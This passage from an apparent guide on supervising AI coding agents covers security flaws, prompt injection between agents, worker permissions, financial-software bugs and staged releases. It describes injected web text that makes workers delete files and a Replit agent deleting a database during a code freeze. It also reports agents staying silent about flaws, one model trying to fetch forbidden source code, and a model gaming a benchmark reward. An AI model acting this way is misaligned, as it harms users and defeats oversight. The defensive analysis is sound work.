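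The 3.4 and 35.4 figures are not directly comparable, because the first compares insecure neighbouring code with no neighbouring code, while the second compares insecure code with secure code. Measured the second way, the backend effect is 7.8 points. The remaining difference may exist because an agent has to rely on the surrounding code to complete a missing function. Sun and colleagues also chose C and C++ tasks that had similar code nearby, so we shouldn't expect a 35.4-point effect in every project.

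Instructions changed the size of the effect but did not remove it. In the C and C++ tasks, the gap ranged from 25 to 49 points across five models when the prompt said nothing about existing code. Telling the agent to follow the project's structure and style widened the gap to 39 to 55 points. With either a warning not to copy bugs or a general security reminder, the gap was 11 to 32 points. In the backend tasks, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code, which suggests that it made agents rely less on all existing code.

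Sun and colleagues asked three of the models to review vulnerable code that they had just written, and the models identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, they cited similar vulnerable code in 76.5% of cases. But the agents rarely warned about the flaw without being asked. Opus 5.5 mentioned it in 11.8% of its final reports on vulnerable code, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 never did.

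A lead should therefore ask for a security review as a separate step after the code is written. The 69.9% figure comes only from code with a known flaw, so it doesn't show how often the same question would produce false alarms on sound code. It also makes sense to fix known vulnerabilities before delegating work near them. If the worker needs an example to follow, the lead can name a function that someone has already checked.

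### Security over several turns

In *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025) turned each of 792 single requests into a sequence of three. The final program had to meet the same requirements and pass the same tests either way. Across 32 models, they report a 20% to 27% drop in correct and secure programs with the sequences. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4, the best model without a coding harness.

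| How the request arrived | Correct and secure | Correct but insecure | Secure share of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 51.9% | 12.7% | 80% |
| Three turns that reorganise the code | 47.7% | 11.1% | 81% |
| Three turns that revise the request | 41.7% | 13.5% | 76% |
| Three turns that add functions | 30.8% | 14.7% | 68% |

Most of the decline came from programs that no longer worked. But when each turn added a function, the correct programs were also less secure.

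OpenAI's o4-mini scored 56.8% when given a single request, but 38.7% when the first two turns built towards the final program. The length of the conversation did not explain the drop, since the model scored 58.0% when the first two turns were about unrelated tasks.

Rawal and colleagues also tried adding a description of the likely vulnerability and how to avoid it. For three of the four models tested, adding it in the last turn worked best. This raised o4-mini's score from 30.6% to 35.5%, still well below the 49.4% it reached on a single request without such help. The lead should therefore repeat the relevant security rules in later instructions, even if the first one included them.

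Older models could also make code less secure when asked to improve it. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) found that vulnerabilities accumulated over ten rounds of revision, even when the prompts asked for better security. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) had GPT-4o revise code repeatedly. When the prompts asked for stronger security, it got worse in 28.6% of the series of revisions.

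The evidence on newer agents is less direct. *PRECEPT* reports that in 26.7% of cases, coding agents working across sessions reintroduced a type of flaw they had already made and fixed. Giving them a growing list of lessons from earlier mistakes cut the rate to 11.5%. A team could keep a similar list in the project's instruction files. It should also add a test for each fixed vulnerability to the tests that the lead runs after every turn.

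### Hostile text that travels between agents

A model's instructions and the material it reads both arrive as text in the same context, and the model can't reliably tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means putting instructions for the agent in a web page, a bug report or a package's documentation.

Delegation lets such text spread from one agent to another. A worker reads the page and includes its instructions or false claims in a report. The lead sees only the report, so it may treat the text as the worker's own finding and pass it to other workers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes such injections as spreading "as trusted summaries".

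The hostile text can also cause damage that never appears in the report. In a test from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a user asked for programming advice from a page that also contained an instruction to delete a file. One worker fetched the page and deleted the file. A second worker, assigned to verify the first one's answer, read the same page, confirmed its headings and topics, and ran the same deletion. The lead gave the user a confident summary that didn't mention the missing file. This single case doesn't establish how often such failures happen, but it shows that a second worker is a poor check if it reads the same hostile text with the same permissions.

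Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured such attacks on a team of six agents that analysed financial documents. Attacks through tool results succeeded 43% of the time, and attacks through messages between agents 31% of the time. They used models from 2024, so these rates may not apply to current ones. Four defences together reduced the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%:

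- digital signatures on messages between agents
- a filter for hostile instructions at each agent's boundary
- tool permissions limited to each agent's role
- a monitor for unusual patterns of messages

Paul and Nandy acknowledge that attackers who adapt to the defences might succeed more often than the fixed set of attacks in this test. A signature also proves only which agent sent a message, so a false report from an agent misled by hostile text will still have a valid signature.

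Claude Code now scans each worker's report before the lead reads it. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the scan looks for text that imitates messages from the harness or a new turn in the conversation, and for references to permission settings. It can add a warning or insert a character that breaks the imitation, but it never removes or rewords anything. A false recommendation in ordinary prose could therefore reach the lead without a warning.

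### Workers with more access than they need

The damage a misled agent can do depends on its access. In Claude Code, a worker gets every tool available to workers unless its definition limits which ones it gets, and Anthropic says the built-in workers inherit the lead's permission rules. If the lead can deploy the program, a worker that only has to find a spelling mistake may be able to deploy it too.

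Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, found a more serious version of this problem in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. Whatever their task, its workers could receive the lead's whole conversation, use the lead's login details as a fallback and run commands. Hostile text in the lead's context could reach every worker that inherited it. If the lead later removed the text, workers already running kept their copies.

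Cai and colleagues propose that ordinary software should check every tool call against two limits. A worker may use only what its role needs, and an agent can't grant access that it doesn't have itself. If A is an agent's access and R is what a role needs, then

A(worker) ⊆ R(role) ∩ A(lead)

Suppose the lead can edit code, run tests and read customer records. A worker whose role is testing could run tests but not read the records. It also couldn't deploy the program, even if someone had mistakenly listed deployment under its role, because the lead can't deploy it either.

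The rule requires the lead to hold every permission that any of its workers needs, so misleading the lead would do more damage than misleading any other agent. The harness could instead give a worker a permission directly, from a list that a person has approved, so that the lead never holds it.

### Invented package names

Programs usually rely on packages, pieces of code that other people have published. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these names and publish harmful code under it. *PackMonitor* (2026) warns that an agent installing the package may run the attacker's code in its own environment, where the code could steal data.

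*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) collected 199,840 answers to programming questions from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were of packages that did not exist. All five models had 104 invented package names in common, so an attacker who registered one of those names could reach users of several providers.

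Within roughly six months, by November 2026, someone had registered real packages under 25 of 2,282 invented names (about 1%). At least one of these packages contained malware, and researchers may have registered others to keep attackers from using the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the package registries removed it.

Churilov did not test agents that can look packages up. A lookup would catch an unregistered name, but once an attacker has registered that name, the lookup will find a real package. The worker should therefore install only packages on an approved list, each pinned to an exact version and digital fingerprint. When a worker wants a new package, a person or a separate reviewer should check who publishes it and why the program needs it.

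### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an AI agent on Replit, a platform for building software from written descriptions, deleted a client company's entire database. It did so against the user's wishes and during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent later wrote that it had made a serious error of judgement, and Replit's chief executive apologised.

Whatever the agent's reasoning, it could delete live data because the freeze was only an instruction and did not remove its access. If the agent had been given a read-only connection, or only a copy of the database, the same mistake would have left the original intact.

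An explicit instruction to stop can make such mistakes rarer, as it did in Sun, Wang and colleagues' hand-off experiments, but a single failure can still lose a database. The software that controls access therefore has to enforce restrictions on actions that can't be undone.

### What each defence can and cannot prevent

| Defence | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials for each worker | One worker can't use another's access, and the lead can cancel one set without stopping the others. | A worker can misuse the access it does have. |
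| No production access | A mistake can't change live data or move real money. | Faulty code can still do harm after release. |
| Isolated environment | Commands can't reach files or programs outside it. | The worker can damage everything inside, including its own code. |
| Restricted network access | The worker can't visit hostile sites or send data to unknown addresses. | An approved site can still contain hostile text or receive private data. |
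| Pinned dependencies | A new or altered package can't enter unnoticed. | The approved version may already be harmful, or may have a flaw that a later version fixes. |
| Approval for actions that can't be undone | The harness waits for a person before it deletes data or sends money. | The person may approve a misleading request, especially after dozens of harmless ones. |

Network restrictions are useful even without an attacker. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to fetch the project's original source code in half of its C and C++ runs. Every attempt failed because the environment had no network access, whereas an instruction not to look would have worked only if the model followed it.

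A separate copy of the repository isolates a worker much less than an isolated machine or container with its own limited credentials. Claude Code can block the worker's commands from changing the main copy, which prevents accidental edits. But a separate folder doesn't by itself restrict the worker's network access or take away a database password, so those limits require the isolated machine or container.

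Human approval works best when requests are rare and specific. The harness should show the person the exact command, the system it will affect and what the person could restore afterwards. A description written by the agent isn't enough, because hostile text may have influenced the agent. Backups can make some deletions reversible, but only if someone has tested restoring from the backups and the agent can't delete them.

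### Permissions for the builder of a payments tool

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that make payments, sorts them by how much they can do without approval, from only giving advice to managing money without anyone approving individual transactions. An agent that builds a payments tool needs no authority over real money, because it can test the tool with invented money.

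For the worker that writes `charge_customer`, the permissions could look like this:

| Access | Does the worker need it? | Suitable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Project files | Yes | It can edit `billing/charge.py` and `tests/test_charge.py`, and read other files it needs. Someone first removes any live keys from the repository and its history. |
| Command line | Yes | It runs inside a container, so it can't reach the developer's own files or saved passwords. |
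| Database | Yes | It gets a temporary database with a `payments` table and invented customers. |
| Payment company | Yes, the test system only | The harness adds a test key to each request, so the key never enters the worker's context. |
| Internet | Very little | It can reach the payment company's test system and a store of approved packages. The payment documentation is already in the project. |
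| Live payment key | No | The harness gives it to the released program, never to the worker. |
| Customer records | No | For a live fault, it gets the relevant log lines without names or card details. |
| Deployment | No | It proposes a change, and a separate system with its own credentials releases the approved version. |
| Starting other workers | No | It asks the lead for help. |
| Permissions and release scripts | No | Only a person can change them, because a changed script could run with the release system's credentials. |

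If this worker follows a hostile instruction in a package's documentation to delete every payment record, it can destroy only the temporary database, which the harness can recreate. If the instruction is to send customer details elsewhere, the worker has none to send.

The same worker could still add a harmful line to `billing/charge.py`, and that line would run with the live key after release. A reviewer with a fresh context should therefore examine the complete change before anyone merges it. The reviewer needs the requirements and the code, but not the worker's report or the web pages the worker read. It should be unable to edit the code, so that hostile text in the change can't cause it to add harmful code itself. For code that moves money, a person should approve the exact version the reviewer examined, and any later edit should cancel that approval.

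## Finding the errors that lose money in financial software

A worker that never handles real money can still write code that loses it after release. Many programming mistakes cause a crash or a failed test, but a mistake in a price, fee or return usually produces a wrong number that can look much like the right one. For example, a backtest, which tests a trading strategy on past prices, can report a 10% profit for a strategy that would have lost 10%. General testing methods still apply, but the lead has to know which mistakes to test for.

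### Wrong units and currencies

London share prices are normally quoted in pence. If a price feed returns 250 for a share worth £2.50 and the program reads it as pounds, it values 1,000 shares at £250,000 instead of £2,500. With a limit of £10,000 per stock, the program would stop buying at 40 shares instead of 4,000. It would run for weeks without reporting an error, and its owner might think the small positions were part of a cautious strategy.

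The usual remedy is to store the unit with the number and refuse to combine amounts in different units. *Vibe-Trading* (Wu, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a workspace for trading agents that does this. Each value carries its currency, its unit and the time it became available. If a data source leaves one of these out, the workspace records it as missing instead of guessing.

### Rounding and overflow

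The $100 bill split three ways lost one cent, but a program that repeats the same kind of mistake can lose more. Suppose a shop pays a fee of 0.25% on each sale. On a sale of $1.99, the fee is just under half a cent, which rounds to zero. A payment company that rounds each fee separately would collect nothing on a million such sales, instead of $4,975. The contract has to state when to round, and a test should compare the sum of many small fees with the fee on the total.

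Very large numbers can also cause errors. BlockSec's *Weekly Web3 Security Incident Roundup* (2026) describes a game, PearlDriver, whose program multiplied the quantity ordered by the price. The developers had switched off the check for results too large to store, so the total for a huge order wrapped round to a tiny amount, as an old car's mileage counter returns to zero. An attacker paid less than a cent for about 7 × 10<sup>58</sup> game tokens and sold some of them. The attack took about $40,000 in total from this and the same trick on four other tokens. A property test with the rule "buying more never costs less" could have exposed the fault if it included very large orders.

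### Orders sent twice

Like `charge_customer`, a trading program must not treat a missing reply as a failure. If a broker accepts an order for 100 shares but the connection fails before the reply arrives, a program that resends the order buys 200 in total.

Vibe-Trading marks an order that gets no reply as unresolved and checks the broker's records before sending it again. For one broker, Alpaca, it also saves the order under its own identifier before sending it, so it can find the order later.

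To test this, the lead needs a simulated broker that accepts an order and then drops the connection. One that only rejects orders would not expose the fault, because it is safe to resend an order that the broker has definitely rejected.

### Stale prices

A price that was correct when it arrived can be out of date by the time a program uses it. The error is harder to see when the program combines two prices of different ages. Suppose one token costs $2,200 and another costs $2,000, so the first is worth 1.10 of the second. Both then rise by 5%, but the program has only updated the second price. It calculates 2,200 / 2,100 ≈ 1.05, which makes the first token appear to have lost almost 5% of its value relative to the second, although the true ratio is still 1.10.

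In a forum post titled *PYTH CBETH price feed is easily manipulated, resulted in me losing $33000*, a user of the lending service Morpho blamed a loss on this kind of fault. The market combined two prices that updated separately, and its code did not check their timestamps. A program should reject any price older than a fixed limit and any pair of prices whose timestamps are too far apart.

### Ignored trading costs

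Suppose a strategy gains 0.05% on each trade before costs, and the broker charges 0.1% to buy and 0.1% to sell. Each trade then loses about 0.15%. If the strategy reinvests everything over 250 trades, a backtest that omits costs shows a gain of about 13%, while a real account would lose about 31%. Real trades often have a further cost, because a buyer usually pays slightly more than a seller receives at the same moment.

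A simple test is to run the program with a constant share price. If the broker charges a total of 20 cents to buy and then sell $100 of shares, the account should end up 20 cents smaller. If the balance is unchanged, the program has left out the broker's charges.

### Future information in a backtest

A program running on past prices has the whole history in memory, including prices a real trader would not yet have seen. Suppose a share closes at 100, 110 and 99 on three consecutive days, and a rule buys after a rise and holds for one day. The rise is known only at the close of day two, so the rule buys at 110 and loses 10% on day three.

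Let P<sub>t</sub> be the closing price on day t, and r<sub>t</sub> = P<sub>t</sub> / P<sub>t−1</sub> − 1 the change that day. Let s<sub>t</sub> be 1 if the price rose on day t, and 0 otherwise. The correct return multiplies each day's change by the previous day's decision:

correct return on day t = s<sub>t−1</sub> × r<sub>t</sub>

faulty return on day t = s<sub>t</sub> × r<sub>t</sub>

| Day | Closing price | Change | Decision at the close | Correct return | Faulty return |
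|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | None | | |
| 2 | 110 | +10% | Buy | 0% | +10% |
| 3 | 99 | −10% | Do not buy | −10% | 0% |

The faulty code credits the rule with the rise that caused it to buy. An account of $1,000 ends at $1,100 on the screen, when it should end at $900. In pandas, a common Python library for tables of data, the difference is one short call that moves each decision to the next day:

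```python
faulty  = signal * returns
correct = signal.shift(1) * returns
```

With this rule, the faulty version never records a losing day, which should make anyone suspicious. Smaller leaks are harder to notice. If a company's quarter ends in March but it publishes its accounts in May, a backtest that uses those accounts in April relies on information that investors did not yet have. Vibe-Trading therefore stores the date each company filed its accounts.

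A lead can test for the fault by changing one price. If day two closes at 90 instead of 110, the position held during day two should stay the same, because the program had to set it at the end of day one. In the faulty code, the position changes. Even the correct version's results are a little optimistic, since it buys at the closing price that triggered the purchase. Using the next day's opening price is safer.

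An agent that writes both the strategy and the simulator can introduce such errors while changing either one. Wu and colleagues separate the two:

r = E(σ; θ, D)

One shared engine produces each result by running a strategy on the data under recorded conditions, such as the period, starting capital and costs. If two runs use the same data and conditions, any difference in their results must come from the strategy. A lead agent can separate the strategy from the engine in the same way by giving the strategy to one worker and making the engine read-only.

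### The Moonwell loss

In February 2026, an error in a price calculation caused heavy losses at Moonwell, a lending service that runs as programs on several blockchains. Borrowers deposit one cryptocurrency as collateral and borrow another. If the collateral becomes worth too little to cover the loan, anyone may repay some of the debt and take collateral in return. Trading bots compete to carry out these liquidations. Moonwell gets the collateral's value from a price feed, called an oracle.

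One of the tokens that Moonwell accepted was cbETH, which represents ether (ETH) held by the exchange Coinbase to earn rewards. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ETH, so its price in dollars needs one multiplication:

dollars per cbETH = (ETH per cbETH) × (dollars per ETH) ≈ 1.12 × 1,960 ≈ 2,200

The loss unfolded as follows:

1. A developer submitted pull request 578, which prepared more of Moonwell's markets for a system that lets Moonwell keep some of the value created by liquidations. For cbETH on the Base blockchain, BlockSec found, the configuration named the feed for the cbETH/ETH rate instead of the combined feed that also includes the dollar price of ETH.
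2. Holders of Moonwell's voting token approved the change, and it took effect at 18:01 UTC on 15 February.
3. Moonwell's program now valued cbETH at about $1.12. Bots immediately began repaying tiny amounts of debt and taking cbETH worth about $2,200 each. They took 1,096 cbETH in all.
4. About four minutes later, the firm managing Moonwell's risks cut the limit on new borrowing almost to zero. Liquidations of existing loans continued, because correcting the feed required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days.

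Because of the error, borrowers lost their collateral and Moonwell was left with about $1.78 million of bad debt, meaning loans with too little collateral behind them. For example, if a borrower owed $1,000 against one cbETH, a bot could repay about $1 and take the token, leaving $999 unpaid. Other users deposited a little collateral and borrowed cbETH at the false price, which added to the bad debt.

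According to The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026), about 181 borrowers lost $2.68 million, net of the debts that the bots repaid for them. Under the plan, which was subject to a vote, they would receive about $310,000 at once and the rest from Moonwell's revenue over up to 12 months.

### Claude's part in the change

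Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, which quotes Moonwell's post-mortem, reports that a Moonwell contributor submitted the pull request with Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymously written article, lists Claude's edits, including handling for invalid numbers, the removal of an unused import and a test that the reported price was above zero. The list does not include choosing the cbETH feed. The co-author credit shows that Claude worked on the change, but not whether Claude or the developer wrote the faulty setting.

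The change passed several reviews and a vote, but the wrong feed went unnoticed. Rekt reports that GitHub's Copilot, an AI reviewer, examined all four changed files and left four comments. People then reviewed the change, and 99.1% of the votes were in favour, according to Rekt. Claude also missed the wrong feed if the setting was already there when it made its edits.

ForkLog reported that a security auditor known as Pashov linked the loss to "vibe coding", which means letting an AI write code with little human checking. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, Pashov later softened this view, accepting that even a senior developer could have made the same mistake. Pashov still criticised the project for testing too little.

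The Moonwell loss involved AI-assisted code, but no public account shows one agent directing another, so it can't be counted as a failure of delegation. It is still relevant to a lead agent because the code looked careful and several reviewers approved it without checking the one number that mattered.

### The check that was missing

The test that the price was above zero passed, because $1.12 is above zero. A useful test would have compared the new price with a trusted one:

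|new price / trusted price − 1| ≤ 0.10

For Moonwell, the left side is |1.12 / 2,200 − 1|, or about 99.9%, so the test would have failed clearly. The trusted price could have been the one Moonwell used just before the change. Mikko Ohtamaa of the firm Trading Strategy, quoted by Protos, similarly said that "there was no test case for price sanity", and added that Claude could have written one.

The best time to run this test was before the vote, because a correction afterwards took five days. A worker could apply the change to a copy of the blockchain, read every token's price before and after, and stop if any had moved by more than the limit. The worker doesn't need to understand why a price is wrong, and one test can cover every market.

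Moonwell already had reason to check for pricing errors. In November 2025, a feed valued one wrsETH, another token based on ether, at about 1.65 million ETH, and an attacker borrowed against it, leaving $3.7 million of bad debt. Another pricing problem a month earlier had left $1.7 million. The same simple comparison would have rejected the November price.

A second price feed might not have stopped the next attack. Harrison (2026), in *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year*, describes how someone reportedly spent $7 million in August 2026 pushing up the price of MAMO, a thinly traded token, and then borrowed almost $9 million against it. A second feed could have confirmed the inflated price, because people were actually paying it. Protecting against this requires limits on how much anyone can borrow against a token that is easy to manipulate.

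Some lending services run price checks continuously. *2026 Week 18 VIPs* (2026), a proposal from the lending service Venus, extends such a system to 19 markets with a threshold of 10%. If the system stops liquidations whenever a price moves by 10%, it will also stop them during a real crash, when lenders need them most.

A badly configured safeguard can itself cause a loss. Aave, another lending service, capped the exchange rate of a token called wstETH to protect against inflated prices. The cap depended on a stored rate and its date, which no longer matched. As Value The Markets' *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations* explains, the cap fell below the real rate, so the program undervalued the token and 34 accounts lost collateral to liquidation. Aave had no bad debt and set out to compensate the users. A safeguard like this therefore needs its own tests, including one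 that confirms it accepts an ordinary price.

### How well agents write trading code

*QuantCode-Bench* (Khoroshilov, Chernysh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can turn a written trading idea into a working program. Its 400 tasks use Backtrader, an open-source Python library for backtests. To pass all four stages, a program must compile, run on past prices without an error, place at least one trade, and be judged by a model to follow the description.

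The table shows four of the 17 models. The last column gives the results when the model received an error report after each failure and could try up to ten times.

| Model | Ran without error | Placed a trade | Passed all four stages | Passed within ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.2% | 77.2% | 75.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.5% | 72.0% | 70.2% | 95.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.8% | 66.2% | 65.0% | 96.0% |
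| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75.8% | 50.0% | 48.8% | 83.8% |

Almost every program compiled. The best models' most common failure was a program that ran normally but never traded, often because its conditions for buying were too strict. This is easy to detect by counting the trades.

Error reports helped much less when the model had misunderstood the task. Across all the models, the share of runs that failed fell from 51.8% on the first try to 18.2% after the last, but the share that the judge rejected for not following the description rose from 2.7% to 5.6%. Part of this rise occurred because more programs got far enough to reach the judge. Still, after many rounds of repair, nearly a third of the remaining failures were programs that ran but did not trade as described.

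Khoroshilov and colleagues saw the same problem when they trained a model on the benchmark. When the reward required only a program that ran and traded, the model learned to submit the same working template whatever the task. Adding the judge to the reward stopped this.

These scores don't measure profit. One of the hard tasks describes a strategy for Snap shares that takes its profit after a gain of 1 cent and accepts a loss of 2 cents. If every trade ended at one of those limits, the strategy would have to win two-thirds of its trades to break even before fees, and a broker's fee of half a cent per share each way would cancel the gain on every winning trade. A model could pass all four stages by perfectly implementing a strategy that loses money. The judge can also miss small mismatches, and none of the stages specifically tests whether the code uses future information.

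### How well agents understand a backtest

*Backtrader-Bench* (Zhao and Raissi, 2026) tests whether agents can run a backtest and read its results correctly. The main set has 30 multiple-choice questions about strategies for Apple shares from 2020 to 2024. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each answered 90% correctly when they could write and run code. The best models without tools averaged 73%.

With tools, both models answered every easy and medium question but only seven of the ten hard ones. Agents most often went wrong on measures that take several steps, such as the maximum drawdown, which is the largest fall from an earlier peak. For the prices 100, 110 and 99, the maximum drawdown is 11 / 110, or 10%. A program that compares the last price with the first would report a plausible fall of 1%.

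Models answering 38 harder questions without tools scored between 16% and 61%, compared with 25% for guessing. Scores dropped most on questions about linked orders and trailing stops, which sell when a price falls a set distance from its peak. Zhao and Raissi had selected the 38 questions because GPT-5.4 failed them without tools, so the low scores are partly by design.

The test with tools had only 30 questions and one run per model, so it can't rank the models precisely. But it does support the rule that a worker should use code to calculate any return or drawdown it reports, and that the lead should check the hard measures against answers worked out by hand for a few prices.

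Vibe-Trading also checks the agent's report. Each number must come from the run that the claim is about, and files that the model wrote do not count as evidence. This catches errors that a search for the number would miss. If strategy A returned 8% and strategy B returned 12%, but the agent writes that A returned 12%, a search of its records for "12%" would find B's result.

The experiments behind this design are small. In one, a model calculated an option price and a measure of possible losses, twice each, on invented data. Another used 24 claims to test whether the checker could tell valid numbers from invented ones and from numbers taken from the wrong run. A third used 250 cases to test the system's limits with network connections switched off. These experiments test whether the mechanisms work as designed, but can't show how much money they would save in real trading.

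### Programs that consult a model while trading

All the faults above can occur in a program that a model wrote but that doesn't call a model while it runs. CAMEL's trading bot, for example, had fixed thresholds for buying and selling, so a developer could test them before using it. Other programs send market data and news to a language model while they run and trade on its answer. These are harder to test, because the model may respond differently to a headline that nobody tried in advance. Backtests are also less reliable, because the model may have learned later prices from its training data.

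Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, examined 15 academic designs of this second kind. None of the papers described a way to halt trading without first waiting for the model to respond. Seven of the designs had published code, and none of that code enforced limits outside the model, either on position size or through a stop-loss, a rule that sells after a set loss. Two ran model-written code without isolating it. Four lacked a component described in their paper or documentation, and in one of them the missing component was the risk agent.

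They then gave three models a position in a stock and a fake headline, and all three sold the whole position. The models did the same after reading the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes in 2000.

Wang and Saxena built a simulated market based on the models' decisions to test what happens when many agents react in the same way. With 400 agents, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks did not start in any of the 300 headline runs. In another experiment without an attacker, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. Automatic halts and firm loss limits outside the model removed both effects.

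The size of these crashes depends on the simulation, in which each agent sold everything in one order and all the orders arrived at nearly the same time. The published code also could not place real orders, so a firm using one of these designs would have to add that connection and could add limits with it. The finding that the limits were missing is more certain, because it comes from reading the code.

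For a bot with a £10,000 daily limit, the model should only propose trades. Ordinary code between the model and the broker should check the price, the currency, the size of the order and the day's total, and should be able to stop trading without any input from the model. The lead can test that code on its own by replacing the model with a short script that proposes deliberately bad orders, such as selling everything at once or buying £1 million of one stock.

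## Releasing the software for live use

A trading bot can pass all its tests and still fail when it trades real money, because tests cover only the situations somebody thought of. Whoever approves the release has to judge how much harm a missed mistake could do before someone noticed it, and whether anyone could undo that harm. Releasing the bot in stages limits the possible harm while the bot first runs under real conditions.

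### Four stages

The table shows how this might work for the bot with a £10,000 daily limit. The figures are examples.

| Stage | What the bot does | Evidence needed to move on | Reasons to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Runs on recorded prices and broker messages, including a crash and an outage | Every order obeys the rules, and a separate calculation gives the same final balance | A forbidden order, or a result nobody can explain |
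| Trial without real transactions | Receives live prices but sends its orders to a simulator | 300 orders without a mistake, and a successful test of the off switch | A repeated order, or a restart that loses track of open orders |
| Small live limits | Spends up to £100 a day on one stock while a person watches | Every order, fee and holding matches the broker's records for a month | Any mismatch with those records, or an alert that nobody answered |
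| Gradual expansion | Spends up to £500, then £2,000, then £10,000 a day | The same checks at each level, including on a busy day | The same signs, or prices that get worse as orders grow |

Each stage can reveal faults that the previous one can't. Recorded prices don't show how the bot handles a slow live feed. A simulator only estimates whether the exchange would have filled each order, so it may miss partial fills and unexpected fees. Small live orders reveal both, but they are too small to show how larger orders might move the market price.

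The team should write down the criteria before each stage begins. It should not treat profit as proof that the code is correct, because a bot that sends every order twice makes twice the profit in a rising market.

The rarer the mistakes a trial has to rule out, the longer it must run. By the same formula as for random tests, n orders without a mistake rule out, at 95% confidence, only error rates above about 3/n. After 300 clean orders, the error rate could still be 1%, which at ten orders per trading day would mean one bad order every two weeks. The formula also assumes that conditions stay the same, so a clean record from a calm month is weak evidence of how the bot would behave in a crash. The bot should return to an earlier stage after any substantial change to the code, the model or the data feed.

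The same stages suit other kinds of software. A program that suggests drug doses could first run on past prescriptions, then make suggestions that no nurse sees, and then work on one ward with a pharmacist confirming every dose. Nobody can take back a wrong dose, so the pharmacist's approval might stay in place permanently. A warehouse robot could start with its motors disconnected and then move slowly in a fenced area.

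### Knight Capital's release

In 2012, a faulty release cost the US broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a series of small decisions.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which could no longer stop when the customer's order was complete.

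In July 2012, Knight added code for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight copied the code to its router's eight servers in stages over several days, but a technician missed one server, and no second person checked. The exchange's programme didn't start until 1 August, so the staged release gave Knight no evidence of how the code would handle live orders.

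When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth server the setting switched on Power Peg. In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by more than 10%, so the error affected other investors too.

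Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software stopped orders when the account exceeded it. At the average pace that morning, the account would have passed the limit in about a second. The main monitoring screen fell behind in heavy trading and didn't display the limits, so anyone watching it had to know them already.

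Staff then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg there too. Reverting to an earlier version is often sensible, but here the earlier version contained the fault. Knight should have disconnected the router before looking for the cause, but it had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it.

Knight had also missed a chance to improve its controls in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used test data in the live market. It fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the 2012 case, without admitting or denying most of the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under the market access rule.

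### Limits and the off switch

Power Peg's stopping rule was inside the program it was supposed to stop, and a later edit disconnected it. Code written by agents has the same weakness and may change every day. For example, the trading bot that left partial fills out of its daily total broke its own spending limit while adding an unrelated feature.

The limits should therefore be in a small separate program, a gateway, that every order must pass through. The gateway holds the only live key, and the agents can't edit it. For each order, it checks that:

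1. The off switch is not on.
2. The order's price is close to a price from an independent source.
3. The order is below the maximum size and doesn't repeat an earlier one.
4. The bot hasn't sent too many orders in the past minute.
5. The order fits within the daily limit.

The last check has to include orders that the exchange hasn't filled yet. Let F be the amount spent today, O the value of open buy orders, v the value of the new order and L the limit. The gateway accepts the order only if

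F + O + v ≤ L

If the bot has spent £6,000 and has £3,000 of open orders, the gateway rejects a new order for £1,500, because the total could reach £10,500. A gateway that counted only completed trades, as Knight's position limits did, would accept it.

A person with an off switch can't replace these limits, because people react slowly. If a faulty bot sends five £200 orders a second and someone stops it after five minutes, it has already sent £300,000 of orders. A bot can also lose £500 a day without exceeding its daily spending limit, so the gateway needs a limit on total losses too. A limit on buying must not prevent the bot from selling what it holds.

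A trading bot's off switch should work even if the bot has crashed. It should block new orders and cancel open ones, then leave a person to decide what to do with the holdings, since selling everything at once can cause another loss. It also has to stop every harmful action. At Moonwell, the response cut new borrowing within minutes, but liquidations continued. Medical equipment may need a different response, because stopping a pump could harm the patient. The safe choice may be to keep it running at a fixed setting and call a nurse.

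### What US and EU trading rules require

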